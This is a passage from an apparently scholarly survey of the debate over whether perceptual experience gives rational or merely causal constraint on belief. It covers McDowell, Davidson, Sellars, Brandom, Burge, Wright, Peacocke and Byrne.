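The other way out is to deny that an interpreter could make any sense of the brain, in which case it has no beliefs. If a being with no contentful states has no experiences either, there is nothing it is like to be the brain, so it has no experience to share with the woman. Many people will object that a working brain must feel something. McDowell can't make this objection, because he has written elsewhere that a brain's going through the motions is no reason to suppose that it has a mind. Byrne thinks this repair fits much of what Davidson wrote.

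The second repair is safer. It gives up the result that the brain is mostly right, but Davidson never needed that result to show that ordinary people are mostly right. Either repair removes the case that was supposed to show what causes and coherence leave out. McDowell can still say that the woman can think about the dog only if her experience reveals it to her, but he then needs another argument for this.

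### Davidson's replies

Davidson replied to McDowell in 1999, complaining first that McDowell had misunderstood his use of causes. Since one of his earliest papers, Davidson had argued that a person's reasons for acting also cause her action, and he thought that beliefs cause other beliefs when people reason. So he accepted that a cause can also be a reason, but he held that experience causes beliefs without being a reason for them.

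Davidson also denied that he gave the senses no role as evidence. He said that the senses deliver perceptual beliefs, and that these have "an ultimate evidential role". People can revise them in the light of further experience, memory and general knowledge. Liang (2002), in *Experience and Rational External Constraint*, wonders on McDowell's behalf how anyone could revise a belief *in the light of* an experience that has no content. Davidson can easily answer that further experience causes further beliefs, which may conflict with the old ones. When the woman turns on the bathroom light and finds herself believing that the tiles are white, that belief gives her enough reason to stop thinking they are grey.

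Davidson replied to the charge that he took content for granted by pointing to his account of it, which he called triangulation. When a child is learning the word "table", the child responds to the table and the teacher, and the teacher responds to the table and the child, approving when the child makes the right sound in the right situations. Many things cause the child's response, including the light that reaches its eyes and the activity of its nerves. But the table is the cause that the child and the teacher share, so the word and the beliefs the child goes on to express with it are about the table. All these relations are causal. The child also learns that it can say "table" and be wrong, and Davidson thinks that having beliefs requires grasping the difference between what one believes and what is so.

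Davidson admitted that triangulation is not sufficient for thought. Some monkeys make different warning sounds for snakes, eagles and lions, and other monkeys respond by climbing, running or hiding. He did not credit these monkeys with beliefs, because they have no language in which to communicate them. Liang thinks this gives McDowell an objection. On Davidson's account, two people who communicate in language must interpret each other, which already requires having thoughts with content. So triangulation presupposes content if it involves language, and does not produce it otherwise.

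This objection is fair if Davidson meant to explain thought in terms of things that don't involve thought. He can reply that he meant only to describe necessary conditions for thought. But then he hasn't shown that these are the only ones, and McDowell can propose another, that experience must give reasons.

Coll Mármol (2007), in *Conceptual schemes and empiricism*, defends Davidson by rejecting the question of how experience gives beliefs their content. Beliefs have content by definition, so there could not be a system of empty beliefs for experience to fill. The question seems to arise only because people separate a scheme of concepts from the raw experience to which it applies. Davidson had argued in 1974 that nobody can draw this separation. If two schemes divided up experience in wholly different ways, speakers using one could not translate the language of the other, and he could make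 no sense of a language that is untranslatable in principle.

McDowell, however, rejects the same separation, which is why he thinks there is no raw experience. He asks whether the states Davidson describes, which have only causal links to the world, would count as beliefs at all, so it doesn't help to point out that beliefs have content by definition.

Davidson's objection to McDowell's own proposal is stronger. McDowell says that in experience people "take in" facts, without necessarily believing them. Davidson found it "entirely mysterious" what this could mean, unless it meant that the world causes people to have certain thoughts. He did not see how the woman's thought that the tile is square could be a reason for anything if she had not yet accepted it. He later said that "an attitude that carries no conviction would be inert". He also argued that an experience has no subjective probability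 (a person's degree of confidence that something is true), so it cannot raise the probability of a belief.

Howard-Snyder objects that this version begs the question. Only states like belief, disbelief and indecision involve a degree of confidence, so requiring every reason to involve one assumes that experiences can't be reasons. The objection doesn't affect the point about conviction, because that point doesn't depend on any theory of probability.

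Coll Mármol turns it into a dilemma for McDowell. If the woman accepts what her experience presents, she has a belief, and Davidson agrees that beliefs are reasons. If she does not accept it, the experience is at most an invitation to believe. The American philosopher Richard Rorty, who also thought that the world merely causes our beliefs, described McDowell's experiences as "foundational beliefs" in a 1998 reply. Coll Mármol rejects this description because experiences could serve as reasons if they were beliefs, but McDowell insists that they are not beliefs.

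### Two senses of "reason for belief"

McDowell can point out that people often offer their experiences as reasons. When we ask a woman why she thinks the tile is square, she says "because it looks square", and nobody objects that only a belief can be a reason. Ayers makes a similar point with a photograph of someone shooting at President Kennedy from the ground. A person who says "look at the photograph" is inviting others to see what it shows, and it would be silly to reply that a photograph is not a belief and so cannot justify one.

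Ginsborg (2006), in *Reasons for Belief*, thinks that Davidson can accept all of this, because "reason" has two senses. Suppose a man believes that it has rained because the streets are wet. When he considers whether it has rained, he thinks about the streets and not about his own mind, and his reason is the fact that the streets are wet. But someone else judging whether he is reasonable will ask what he believes about the streets. If he believes that they are wet, it is reasonable of him to conclude that it has rained, even if they are dry. In this sense his reason is a state of mind. I will call the first a fact-reason and the second a state-reason.

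Davidson's claim that only a belief can be a reason for a belief is about state-reasons. He did not need to deny that people can cite sensations, photographs or wet streets in support of what they think. If a woman can say "because it looks square", then the look of the tile can be a fact-reason for her, just as wet streets can. It doesn't follow that her experience, apart from anything she believes, makes her belief reasonable. McDowell needs her experience to be a state-reason, since otherwise he and Davidson would not disagree.

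Ginsborg then argues that experience, as Davidson conceives it, cannot be a state-reason. A person's state of mind is a state-reason only if she takes some fact to count in favour of her belief. Ginsborg imagines a woman who believes that she is overweight and therefore goes to the doctor, who tells her that her cholesterol is too high and that she needs to exercise. Her belief about her weight caused her belief about exercise, and the two are related in content, since overweight people usually need exercise. But the first is not her reason for the second unless she takes her weight to count in its favour. So one state can cause another with a suitably related content without being a reason for it. If this is right, a non-conceptual experience does not become a state-reason just by causing a belief with the same content.

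McDowell wants the world itself, not some appearance that stands between her and the world, to be the woman's reason for believing that the tile is square. So the fact she takes to count in favour of her belief must be that the tile is square. But if she took that fact to count in favour of her belief at all, she would have to take it to settle the matter, and she would already believe that the tile is square. Nobody thinks "it is square, which is some reason to believe that it is square, though other things count against it". The same goes for the fact that she sees that it is square. An experience that stops short of belief therefore can't be a state-reason in the way that McDowell needs.

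McDowell uses an example to argue that experience can give reasons for belief. A woman looks at a brown sweater in normal light but wrongly thinks that the lighting makes colours impossible to judge, so she forms no belief about its colour. When she learns that the light was normal, she says that she saw that the sweater was brown. McDowell holds that she was entitled to believe this all along, because the fact was available to her in her experience.

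Gersel and Jensen (2018), in *Introduction*, use the example of milk to distinguish two ways of providing a reason. Milk provides nutrition by being nutritious, but a milkman provides it by delivering the milk. Perhaps experience is like the milkman, and gives people reasons by making facts available to them without being a reason itself.

Ginsborg objects that a fact can be available to someone who hasn't noticed it. Someone at a dinner table may be so absorbed in conversation that she never notices a bowl of fruit in plain view. The fact that it is there is still available to her, in the sense that she need only pay attention to notice it. If availability gives the woman with the sweater a reason, Ginsborg does not see why it would not give the diner one too. But McDowell would not want to say that the diner has a reason, because he insists that a person's reasons must be reasons from her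 own point of view.

The two cases do seem to differ. The woman with the sweater can learn its colour later, from memory, by correcting her mistake about the light, whereas the diner has nothing to remember and would have to look again. So experience made the sweater's colour available to the woman in a way that it did not make the fruit available to the diner. This supports McDowell's claim that experience can put a person in touch with a fact that she does not yet believe. It does not show that the colour counted as a reason from her point of view at the time. The sweater's looking brown did count for her, but she thought that the lighting outweighed it.

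A philosopher willing to let appearances be reasons could build on that by saying that the woman takes the fact that the tile looks square to count in favour of its being square. She could do so without being certain, since looks can mislead. Ginsborg sets the proposal aside because it does not fit McDowell's view of experience as openness to the world itself. She adds in a note that it has another difficulty, because the state-reason would then seem to be, as Davidson said, the woman's *belief* about how the tile looks and not her experience.

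Ginsborg thinks that McDowell is right to ask how beliefs can be about the world at all, and that this question raises a serious difficulty for Davidson. But she thinks McDowell's own proposal faces a difficulty at least as serious, because the experiences that are supposed to give beliefs their content cannot be reasons in the sense he requires.

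## Sellars, Brandom and Burge: warrant the believer need not be able to explain

Davidson thought that the senses cause beliefs and that reasons come in only once a person has beliefs. Several philosophers agree that the senses cause beliefs but think that some ways of causing them are better than others. On their views, a perceptual belief can be warranted, which means roughly that it is a good belief to hold for someone who wants the truth, even if the believer could not say what is good about it. Koons, following Sellars, traces the warrant to a shared practice with a long history, Brandom to other people who can vouch for the believer, and the American philosopher Tyler Burge to the workings of perception itself.

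### Sense impressions

Sellars thought seeing is partly conceptual. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* he wrote that an experience contains a claim. If a tile looks green to a woman, her experience contains the claim that the tile is green. If she accepts the claim, she says she sees that the tile is green. If she suspects the lighting, she says only that it looks green. McDowell agrees with this much. As McDowell (2019) argues in *Why is Sellars's essay called "Empiricism and the philosophy of mind"?*, Sellars wanted to reform empiricism, not abolish it. On this reading, experience gives people knowledge of the world, but only if they already know a good deal else.

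The woman could still think that the tile is green even with her eyes shut. Sellars held that seeing it also involves a sense impression, which uses no concepts and is not about anything. He treated impressions much as physicists treat particles that nobody can observe. We suppose that impressions exist because they explain why things can look green even when nothing green is there.

According to Willem deVries's review of *The Engaged Intellect*, Sellars thought that impressions resemble and differ from one another in ways that match the resemblances and differences among their typical causes. An impression of green is not green in the way that the tile is, just as the groove on a vinyl record is silent, though the differences along it match the differences between the notes. In *Science and Metaphysics* (1967), Sellars said that impressions with such a structure could "guide minds" that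 already have concepts to form thoughts about particular objects in space and time.

McDowell attacked this idea in his Woodbridge Lectures, published in 1998, by asking what "guide" means. If it means only that impressions cause thoughts, then they do not count in favour of any thought, and Sellars ends up with Davidson's view. If it means that impressions make it right to think one thing rather than another, then they must already have conceptual form. Sellars denies that they do, so he would be committing the mistake he himself named the Myth of the Given.

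McDowell thinks seeing needs no such guide. When a woman sees a translucent pink cube, her seeing is a thought and a sensory state at once. Such thoughts, he writes, "are sensory consciousness, suitably informed". A sensation of pink is then only what remains of her experience when we ignore the cube's shape and position.

DeVries doubts this. A person can have a pink after-image to the left of a blue one, though neither is anywhere in the room, so something spatial seems to belong to sensation itself. He also objects to McDowell's view that thought shapes a person's sensory consciousness only when she perceives how things really are, and merely seems to shape it when she hallucinates. DeVries finds it hard to understand how thought could shape sensory consciousness correctly but never incorrectly.

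These are good objections to McDowell's alternative, but they do not show that impressions guide thought in the sense he was asking about. A groove guides a needle without giving it a reason to follow. Sellars could accept the comparison, because he wanted impressions to explain why people's thoughts vary as the things around them vary, and explaining a thought is not the same as justifying it. On his view, the non-conceptual part of experience constrains belief causally, though in a finely structured way. McDowell concludes that this leaves Sellars with coherentism, but that would follow only if a belief had to get its warrant either from impressions or from its fit with other beliefs. Koons tries to show that there is another source.

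### How trained responses become judgements

Koons assembles his account from several of Sellars's papers from the 1950s and 1960s, filling in steps that Sellars left out. It starts with a child learning the word "red". Sellars pointed out that she can't learn it by following a rule to call red things "red", because she would have to recognise red things *as* red to follow the rule, and so would already need the concept. Adults would face the same problem each time they used the word if they relied on the rule. At some point people must simply respond to what is in front of them. Sellars called these trained responses "tied behaviour".

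The training can work because children already respond differently to different things. A one-year-old who finds her way around the furniture shows some awareness of solid objects, though she has no concept of solidity. Koons calls such abilities protoconcepts. Other animals have them too, and Koons thinks the senses may work the same way in people and other higher animals. People differ from other animals in what they can do with their responses.

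They can, for example, use the same word when the object is absent. The child who says "blue" when she sees her cup can also say that the blue cup is in the cupboard, and work out that it is not the red one. Sellars thought that "blue" is a word, and not just a noise that blue things set off, only because it also has these uses.

Koons then has to explain how rules can govern a response if the speaker is not following them. A parrot that squawks "red" at red things behaves as the rule requires, but not because of the rule. Sellars looked for something between following a rule and merely conforming to it, and found a model in evolution. Species change because of the advantages of fitting their surroundings, although nobody plans the change. Koons borrows the philosopher Mark Lance's idea that criticism shapes the use of words as natural selection shapes species. Once people can talk about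 their own words, they can argue over how to use them. They argue, for instance, that a marriage does not have to take place in a church, and eventually most people stop assuming that it does. Usage moves towards the rules because people criticise one another for breaking them.

The same applies to a child who says "green" when she sees something red. Her response would only be unusual in a community without any way to talk about words, but in ours it is incorrect, and an adult can tell her so.

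Koons adds that someone who can tell good viewing conditions from bad ones is justified in a perceptual belief unless there is some reason to doubt it, and that the doubter must provide the reason. He thinks we rightly treat other people's testimony the same way. The senses' reliable responses to features of the world support this default, as do the centuries people have spent correcting how they describe what they see, for instance when an observation differs from the one their theory led them to expect. Koons concludes that some causal connections between the world and the brain "count as rational relations".

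This conclusion is stronger than his account supports. In chess, sliding a piece of wood across a board counts as a move because of the rules. Koons has explained how a woman's response to a tile could count as a move of this kind, but the sensation that prompted her response is more like the muscle that moved the player's hand. In a note, Koons himself puts sensations outside the space of reasons because nobody can revise a sensation. When an observation upsets a theory, the observer's belief counts against the theory, while the sensation behind the belief constrains her only causally, as Davidson thought.

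Koons's account does improve on simple coherentism, since a perceptual belief has some warrant before anyone compares it with other beliefs. Davidson also thought that beliefs start with a presumption in their favour, but he based this on an argument about interpretation, whereas Koons bases it on reliable senses and a practice of criticism. Both are necessary, since astrologers criticised one another for centuries without coming to track any influence of the planets. Koons admits that he knows no argument for the reliability of the senses that does not already rely on them. This would be a serious gap in an answer to a sceptic, but he is asking how perception constrains belief, and he is entitled to assume that perception is reliable.

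### Brandom: constraint by the facts or by experience of them

McDowell's objection to Davidson relies on the demand that a theory of perception make it intelligible how the world constrains thinking rationally and not merely causally. Brandom calls this demand the "rational constraint constraint" and argues that his own view satisfies it. On his view, the facts cause a trained perceiver's judgements, and other people supply the rational constraint.

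Brandom accepts the demand and several ideas behind it. He agrees that the world must settle how it would be *correct* to apply a concept, that concepts get their content partly from their place in reasoning, and that a state nobody could criticise in the light of the facts would not be about the facts. He denies only that any of this requires experiences with conceptual content that come before judgement. He doesn't deny that there are such experiences, but he thinks McDowell has given no reason why there must be, and he calls McDowell's step from constraint by the world to constraint by experience a non sequitur.

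Brandom offers reliabilism as a view that meets the demand without them. On this view, a true perceptual belief counts as knowledge if it comes from a process likely, in the relevant circumstances, to produce true beliefs. He does not make the more ambitious claim here that reliability could also explain how beliefs get their content.

Brandom points out that calling someone reliable involves endorsing an inference, and so is more than a causal claim. When a friend takes the woman's word that her tile is square, he reasons that if she has come to believe this in good light, it is true. Davidson's interpreter also treats the facts as a standard when she compares what a speaker says about the weather with the weather.

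McDowell wrote that the constraint on our judgements must be one "we can appeal to" in showing that they are justified. Brandom thinks McDowell reads "we" as "each of us", so that the woman herself has to be able to make the appeal. If "we" includes her friend, he can make the appeal instead. Brandom blames McDowell's reading on a habit of thinking about a single mind facing the world, which he traces to the American philosopher C. I. Lewis, author of *Mind and the World Order*.

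*No Experience Necessary* (2000) distinguishes the claim that people could not know about the world without experience from the claim that their concepts would have no content without it. Brandom finds both claims in McDowell. He regards conscious experience as a detail of how observation happens to work in human beings. He thinks creatures could observe tiles as well as we do if tiles reliably caused them to make the right judgements, with nothing in consciousness in between. On his view, non-conceptual states constrain a perceiver's judgements only causally, and the rational constraint comes from the facts by way of other people.

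### McDowell's replies

McDowell answered in 1996 that the perceiver herself has to be responsive to the constraint. Temple (2017) reports in *Answering Dreyfus's Challenge* that McDowell thinks she must have in view both the fact and its "status as a rational constraint". McDowell conceded that in some cases the justification might come only from someone else, but insisted these cases are not typical.

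His later replies concern Sellars's requirement that a person who reports "This is green" know that she is reliable about such things. Brandom thinks this requirement is a mistake because it would turn seeing into reasoning. The speaker would have to notice an inclination to say "green", remind herself that such inclinations are usually right in good light, and conclude that the thing is green, which nobody does when looking at things. So Brandom allows her to bring up her reliability only afterwards, and then goes further, holding that she may know nothing about it as long as someone else does.

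McDowell agrees that nobody looks at things like this but denies that Sellars required it. Sellars distinguished two ways in which one piece of knowledge can rest on another. Someone may infer from the wet streets that it has rained. A report that a tile is green rests in a different way on the speaker's knowledge that the light is good for telling colours. She can mention the light as soon as someone challenges her, though she did not use it as a premise. McDowell thinks her own reliability works the same way. If she says "I can tell a green thing when I see one", she is explaining why she has the authority to speak, not offering evidence that this thing is green.

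The distinction is convincing. A witness who says that she was standing two metres from the car is showing that she was in a position to see its colour, not arguing that it was red. So Brandom was wrong to think that a perceiver who knows her own credentials must be inferring what she sees from them, and he loses one of his reasons for moving the justification to someone else.

But McDowell's defence of Sellars does not support his own claim that experience has conceptual content. A creature like Brandom's, with no conscious experience of tiles, could also know that it was reliable and say so when challenged. In *McDowell's New Conceptualism*, Gersel, Jensen and Thaning develop a model of perceptual justification from McDowell's reading of Sellars, and argue that it makes finding some other motivation for conceptualism *more* urgent.

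### A reason that only someone else has

Suppose that an optician's careless remark has convinced the woman in the bathroom that she is hopeless at judging shapes, though she is as good as ever. She finds herself thinking that the tile is square and mentions this on the telephone. Her friend, who knows how good she is, should believe that it is square. But it would be odd to say that she should believe it too, since she thinks her impressions of shape are worthless. Her friend's reason doesn't change this until he tells her about it. She then has a reason of her own, but it is a belief about her reliability, which Davidson would have accepted as a reason.

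In Ginsborg's terms, the perceiver's good record is a fact that counts in favour of her belief, but it makes only her friend reasonable, because only he takes it into account. A reason that only someone else has therefore constrains what that other person ought to believe. It constrains the perceiver in a weaker sense, by giving other people a standard to hold her to, much as a speed limit applies to a driver who missed the sign even though it isn't guiding her.

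Brandom may not need more than this. McDowell's original worry was how thinking can be answerable to the world, and the woman's belief is answerable to the tile if the tile makes it right or wrong and other people can correct her. But Brandom leaves out what most people think the look of the tile does for the person looking at it. Temple finds a related oddity in the view. Brandom has to say that adults have two kinds of awareness, one they share with other animals and one that consists in making judgements, and that the first contributes to the second only by causing it.

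If the friend comes over to check the tile, it causes a judgement in him, just as it did in her. If her judgement needed someone else to bring it under rational constraint, so does his. Brandom can reply that the chain needs no last person, because everyone's judgements are open to everyone else's criticism. In the same way, a banknote is worth something to each person because others will accept it, and nobody has to accept it first. But the shape of a tile, unlike the value of a banknote, does not consist in how people treat it. McDowell can fairly ask how people who are each related to the tile only causally could together be any better placed to treat the tile itself as a reason.

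### Burge's perceptual entitlement

In *Perceptual Entitlement* (2003), Burge divides warrant into two kinds. A *justification* consists in reasons that the believer can grasp, while an *entitlement* is a warrant that she may be unable to grasp, even on reflection. Burge thinks that ordinary perceptual beliefs rest on entitlement, and his account of it does not rely on other people. Small children and some animals have no concept of reliability or of normal conditions, but he thinks that they know a good deal about their surroundings by looking. In his view, philosophers who demand that a perceiver be able to defend her beliefs make perception far too intellectual.

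Unlike Sellars's impressions, Burge's perceptual states are about things. When someone looks at a plate from an angle, the image on her retina is an ellipse, but her visual system represents the plate as round, and this representation can be accurate or inaccurate. Burge thinks the ability to represent the same shape as stimulation changes is a mark of genuine perception and does not require concepts. Perceptual states get their content from the environment in which they developed. Roughly, a state represents something as square partly because interactions with square things played the right part in how creatures came to have such states.

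The entitlement, like the content of perceptual states, comes from successful dealings with the environment. Because perceptual states get their content this way, a well-functioning visual system will be reliable in the kind of environment in which it developed. A woman is entitled to a belief if her vision is working properly, the belief correctly puts into concepts what her vision represents, and she has no reason for doubt.

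Burge's account resembles reliabilism, since both make warrant depend on facts that the believer may not know. But a simple reliabilist asks whether the process that produced the belief is reliable where the believer now is. Suppose that someone connects a woman's brain overnight to a computer that simulates her house. Her beliefs about her bathroom are now false, and the process that produces them is unreliable. The simple reliabilist has to say that they have lost their warrant, although nothing has changed from her point of view. Burge says that she is still entitled to them, because her vision is working as it should and is reliable in the environment that gave her visual states their content. Conversely, if a woman's eyesight distorted shapes, her beliefs about shapes would become reliable in a hall of mirrors that happened to cancel the distortion. But on Burge's account she would not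 be entitled to them, because her vision would still be unreliable in the normal environment. He also holds that reliability is not enough by itself, and that the warrant has to come from the perceiver's own competence.

Burge's notion gives a good answer to McDowell's contrast between justifications and excuses. Suppose a hypnotised man believes that there is a wasp in the room, and a woman believes that an oblong tile is square because someone has arranged mirrors to make it look square. Both beliefs are false and neither person is to blame. But the woman, unlike the man, has done something well. She has used a competence that normally leads to the truth, and an unusual arrangement has defeated it, as a gust of wind can defeat a good archer. Calling them both "excused" hides this difference.

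Burge does not conclude that her perceptual state was her reason, because he thinks that reasons have propositional content and perceptual states do not. He therefore agrees with McDowell that non-conceptual experience gives no reasons, but disagrees that it can only cause or excuse belief. He thinks it also constrains belief by warranting it. This constraint is more than causal, because it bears on whether the belief is a good one. But it is not rational constraint in McDowell's sense, because it does not work by giving the believer a reason.

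McDowell replies to Burge in *Perception as a Capacity for Knowledge* (2011). He objects that a warrant a person could have for a false belief falls short of what she has when she sees that the tile is square, because she can see that it is square only if it is. He also denies that he is requiring her to have a sophisticated theory of perception. It is enough that she can say "I see it".

McDowell does not have to deny that children and animals know things either. In his 2018 paper, he allows that an animal fleeing from a predator is responding to something that is in fact a reason to flee. But the animal does not respond to it *as* a reason, because it cannot step back and ask whether it should be fleeing. People can, because they have language, and he thinks this makes their knowledge different in kind.

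Burge and McDowell still disagree about what language changes. Burge can accept that adults step back, ask questions and find reasons, while holding that these abilities add to an entitlement adults share with children. McDowell thinks that learning a language transforms perception itself. His example of the fleeing animal does not settle which view is right. The ability to question a belief shows that adults can gain or lose warrant in ways an animal cannot, but not that the warrant they had before questioning it was of a different kind from the animal's.

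### Trust in a working faculty

Wright questions an assumption McDowell takes over from Davidson, that whatever justifies a belief must have a suitably related content. When a person infers that it has rained from the fact that the streets are wet, one belief supports another, and it can do so only because their contents are related in this way. McDowell replaces the first belief with an experience but otherwise keeps the pattern. The woman's experience that the tile is square supports her belief that it is, much as a premise supports a conclusion. Wright calls this the "quasi-inferential" conception and asks why perception should fit it. If McDowell is right that something other than a belief can justify a belief, perhaps it needn't have a related content either.

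Wright suggests that a belief may be justified simply because the believer justifiably takes it to come from a faculty in good working order. He mentions memory and mathematical intuition as well as perception. Someone who remembers locking the door this morning does not usually infer from a memory image that she locked it. She believes it because she trusts her memory. Similarly, a woman who trusts her eyes in good light could be justified in believing that the tile is square without using an experience as a premise. Her justification would not depend on coherence with her other beliefs, and because she does the trusting herself, it would not depend on a friend's opinion of her eyesight either.

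One may ask what justifies her trust. Koons could find no argument for the reliability of the senses that did not depend on using them, and Wright's review does not offer one. In *Warrant for Nothing* (2004), Wright argued that people may rationally trust some things without evidence, because every inquiry has to take something for granted. Burge avoids the problem in another way, since his perceivers need eyes that work but do not need to trust them.

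Trust of this kind is also very general. If the tile had been round, the woman would have believed that it was round, and her trust in her eyes would have supported that belief equally well. Her trust explains why she may rely on whatever her eyes lead her to believe, but on this account the explanation of why they led her to believe *square* is causal. So Wright's first suggestion leaves non-conceptual experience with a causal role, though the believer herself has some warrant for the resulting belief.

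Oddly, McDowell's account of Sellars has the same feature. McDowell explains that when the woman mentions the good light, she defends her authority to say something about colours, whatever she goes on to say. He and Wright therefore agree about much of what she could say in her own defence. McDowell would add that something must also make it right for her to say "green" and not "blue", and that what she sees does this. Wright expects McDowell to object that, without the quasi-inferential pattern, there is no account of how perceptual beliefs get their content. McDowell made the same objection to Davidson. Burge, at least, has an answer to it, because on his view perceptual states already have content before anyone forms a belief.

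Wright's second suggestion keeps the quasi-inferential pattern. McDowell thinks that the content of an experience can support a belief only if *having* the experience involves using concepts. Wright suggests that there could be an experience that anyone could have, with or without the concept of a square, but that calls for one particular response from people who have the concept. A toddler and her mother could then have the same experience of the tile. The mother would have "no rational option" but to allow that the tile may be square, while the toddler could not consider the question.

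Wright supports this with a comparison from McDowell's book. McDowell says that facts are conceptual, meaning only that people can think them. It can be a fact that there is a square tile under the floor of an abandoned house even if nobody has ever thought so. Wright asks why experiences could not be conceptual in the same sense. Such an experience would rationally constrain the mother even though its occurrence did not depend on her concepts. But Wright does not explain how an experience that requires no concepts could call for the concept of a square rather than some other concept. Peacocke tries to explain this.

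## Peacocke and Byrne: non-conceptual experience can be a reason

Peacocke's explanation develops an idea from Gareth Evans. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Evans described people as gathering information through their senses, storing it in memory and passing it on to one another. Someone who has seen a tile is in an information state, which represents the tile as being a certain way. Evans held that a person can be in such a state without using concepts. She needs concepts to make a judgement based on it, so in judging she moves from a state with non-conceptual content to one with conceptual content. Kelly, in *What Makes Perceptual Content Non-conceptual?*, regards explaining this move as a central problem of Evans's book.

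Evans also thought that information states do not depend on belief, since the Müller-Lyer illusion persists in someone who knows the lines are equal. *Nonconceptual Content and the Nature of Perceptual Experience* lists this among the main reasons for thinking that experience has non-conceptual content. It is a weak reason against McDowell, who also thinks that perceivers can decline to believe what they seem to see.

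On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, Evans holds that perceptual information is unconscious until it reaches a system that thinks and applies concepts. If so, the tile doesn't look any way to the woman until she applies concepts to it, and it is hard to see how a state she is not conscious of could be her reason for anything. Peacocke avoids this problem by placing non-conceptual content in conscious experience.

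### Seeing a tile as square

A square tile with one edge towards the woman usually looks square to her. If she turns it by 45 degrees, it may look like a diamond, though its shape hasn't changed. Peacocke (2001), in *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?*, uses this example from the physicist Ernst Mach to argue that an experience represents a shape *in a certain way*. The woman sees the tile as symmetrical about the lines that cut its sides in half when it looks square, and about the lines that cut its corners in half when it looks like a diamond. The tile always has both symmetries, and the two experiences differ in which of them she sees.

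She can have either experience without the concept of symmetry. Peacocke compares this to hearing middle C together with the F sharp above it, which a listener who knows no music theory can hear as an augmented fourth or as a diminished fifth. The listener does not need these terms to hear the notes that way, although theorists need them to describe how the notes sound.

Although such experiences require no concepts, they can be correct or incorrect. Peacocke had used the notion of a scenario to explain how in *A Study of Concepts* (1992). Debarry, in *Conteúdos da experiência perceptual e as demandas da racionalidade* ("Contents of Perceptual Experience and the Demands of Rationality"), describes a scenario as a way of filling the space around a perceiver. It is centred on her body, with directions running up and down, forwards and backwards, and left and right, and it specifies the surfaces,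 textures and light in each place. Her experience is correct if the space around her is filled in this way. A scale model of a room can be accurate in much the same sense, though it contains no sentences.

With these ideas, Peacocke can explain why the woman's judgement is rational:

1. Her experience represents the tile as having a certain shape, and she sees this shape as symmetrical about the lines that cut its sides in half.
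2. If the experience is correct, the tile has that shape, and anything with that shape is square.
3. A person has the concept SQUARE only if she is willing to judge that a thing is square when it looks this way to her and she takes her experience at face value.
4. The woman has the concept, and she has no grounds for distrusting her eyes or the light, so she is entitled to take her experience at face value.
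5. It is therefore rational for her to judge "that is square".

The third step explains why an experience that requires no concepts should call for the concept of a square, a question Wright's proposal left open. The same experience does not make it rational to judge "that is a regular diamond", even though every square is one. Peacocke treats these as two concepts because someone could rationally accept that a floor plan is square without accepting that it is a regular diamond. Each concept is tied to a different way the same shape can look.

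Byrne, discussing the 1992 version, thought it explained little, because it seemed to him to say only that an accurate experience of this kind is an infallible sign of a square. But Peacocke's third step adds something to that. A person could understand what a disease was without being ready to diagnose it from a rash, even if the rash were an infallible sign of it. By contrast, if a woman saw the tile in this way, trusted her eyes and still could not tell whether it was square, Peacocke would doubt that she had the everyday concept of a square.

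Peacocke does not think the woman infers that the tile is square, because in his view inference links only conceptual contents. But he thinks her step from experience to belief needs the same sort of backing as an inference. Someone who concludes that it is raining from the fact that it is raining and cold need not know any logical theory, but there must be an explanation, in terms of what "and" means, of why such a step never leads from truth to falsehood. Similarly, the woman need not know Peacocke's theory, as long as some such theory is true.

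Peacocke also argues from how people learn concepts. Suppose that a teacher shows a child a pyramid to teach her the concept. What the child sees must be enough to justify calling the thing a pyramid, since people can apply the concept just by looking. But her experience cannot already involve the concept, or she would not need the lesson. Peacocke concludes that she sees the pyramid's shape non-conceptually. In *Nonconceptual content*, Speaks (2009) objects that experience could explain how people come to have a concept even if nobody could have the experience without thereby having the concept. The child's first sight of a pyramid might give her the concept immediately. This is plausible for a concept like *that shade*, but less so for PYRAMID. A child may need to see several pyramids before she can tell them from cones, and presumably she sees something of their shape in the meantime.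 McDowell would have to say that she sees it by means of simpler concepts.

### Reasons a person can state

McDowell grants that something with non-conceptual content can be related to a judgement in such a way that the judgement is true if the content is correct. But he denies that this gives the *perceiver* a reason. Debarry reports McDowell's comparison with a skilled cyclist going round a bend. An observer could show that each shift of the cyclist's weight is right, given that he wants to stay upright and keep going. It doesn't follow that the cyclist has reasons for these movements, since he makes them without needing any. McDowell asks why the step from experience to judgement wouldn't be like that if experience were non-conceptual.

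McDowell therefore requires that a person be able to give the reasons for which she believes something. This is the articulability requirement, and a minimal statement of her reasons is enough to meet it. In his view, anything she can state belongs to the sphere of concepts.

He concedes that if someone had mastered Peacocke's theory, the non-conceptual content of her experience could be her reason for believing that a tile is square. But Peacocke means his account to apply to everyone who can see and judge, and most people have never heard of non-conceptual content.

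Peacocke replies that nobody needs the theory. He isn't sure that reasons must be articulable, but if they must, the woman can say "I believe it's square because it looks that way". Her phrase "that way" expresses a concept, but it refers to a way of looking, which need not be conceptual, just as someone can say "that tune" without the tune being made of concepts. McDowell also insists that a rational person must be able to examine the relation between her experience and her judgement, and he thinks she couldn't do this if only the judgement were conceptual. Peacocke answers that she can ask whether something's looking that way is a reason to think it's square.

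Bill Brewer, who shares McDowell's view, thinks that she could recognise such a reason only indirectly. She would have to notice that she is in a certain kind of mental state, know that states of this kind are reasons for believing that a thing is square, and conclude that she has such a reason. Peacocke agrees that it would be unacceptable if she had to reason this way. But he thinks that her question concerns tiles and how they look, and that she can answer it with the same ability she uses whenever she sees that something is square. A native speaker decides in much the same way whether a sentence sounds right, without first classifying her own reactions.

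McDowell can reply that "that way" expresses a concept already at work in the experience, as he says of "that shade". Peacocke points out that in *Mind and World* this concept involves an ability to recognise the shape or colour again, and that nobody can recognise a shape or colour the first time she sees it, though her experience of it is already specific.

### Byrne's reply

Byrne does not rely on Peacocke's theory and admits he is not confident he knows what Peacocke's argument is. He grants McDowell the articulability requirement and argues that it does not lead to McDowell's conclusion.

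1. Suppose that a person's reason must be one that she can state, at least minimally.
2. Then the woman must be able to recognise that she is having an experience that is accurate only if the tile is square. Saying "because it looks square" is enough to show this.
3. In saying so, she expresses a *belief* about how the tile looks. This belief involves the concept SQUARE, but the experience that it is about need not.
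4. If the experience is to be her reason for judging that the tile is square, she must have the concept SQUARE. But anyone who makes that judgement has the concept already.
5. So the requirement gives no grounds for thinking that she needed the concept in order to have the experience.

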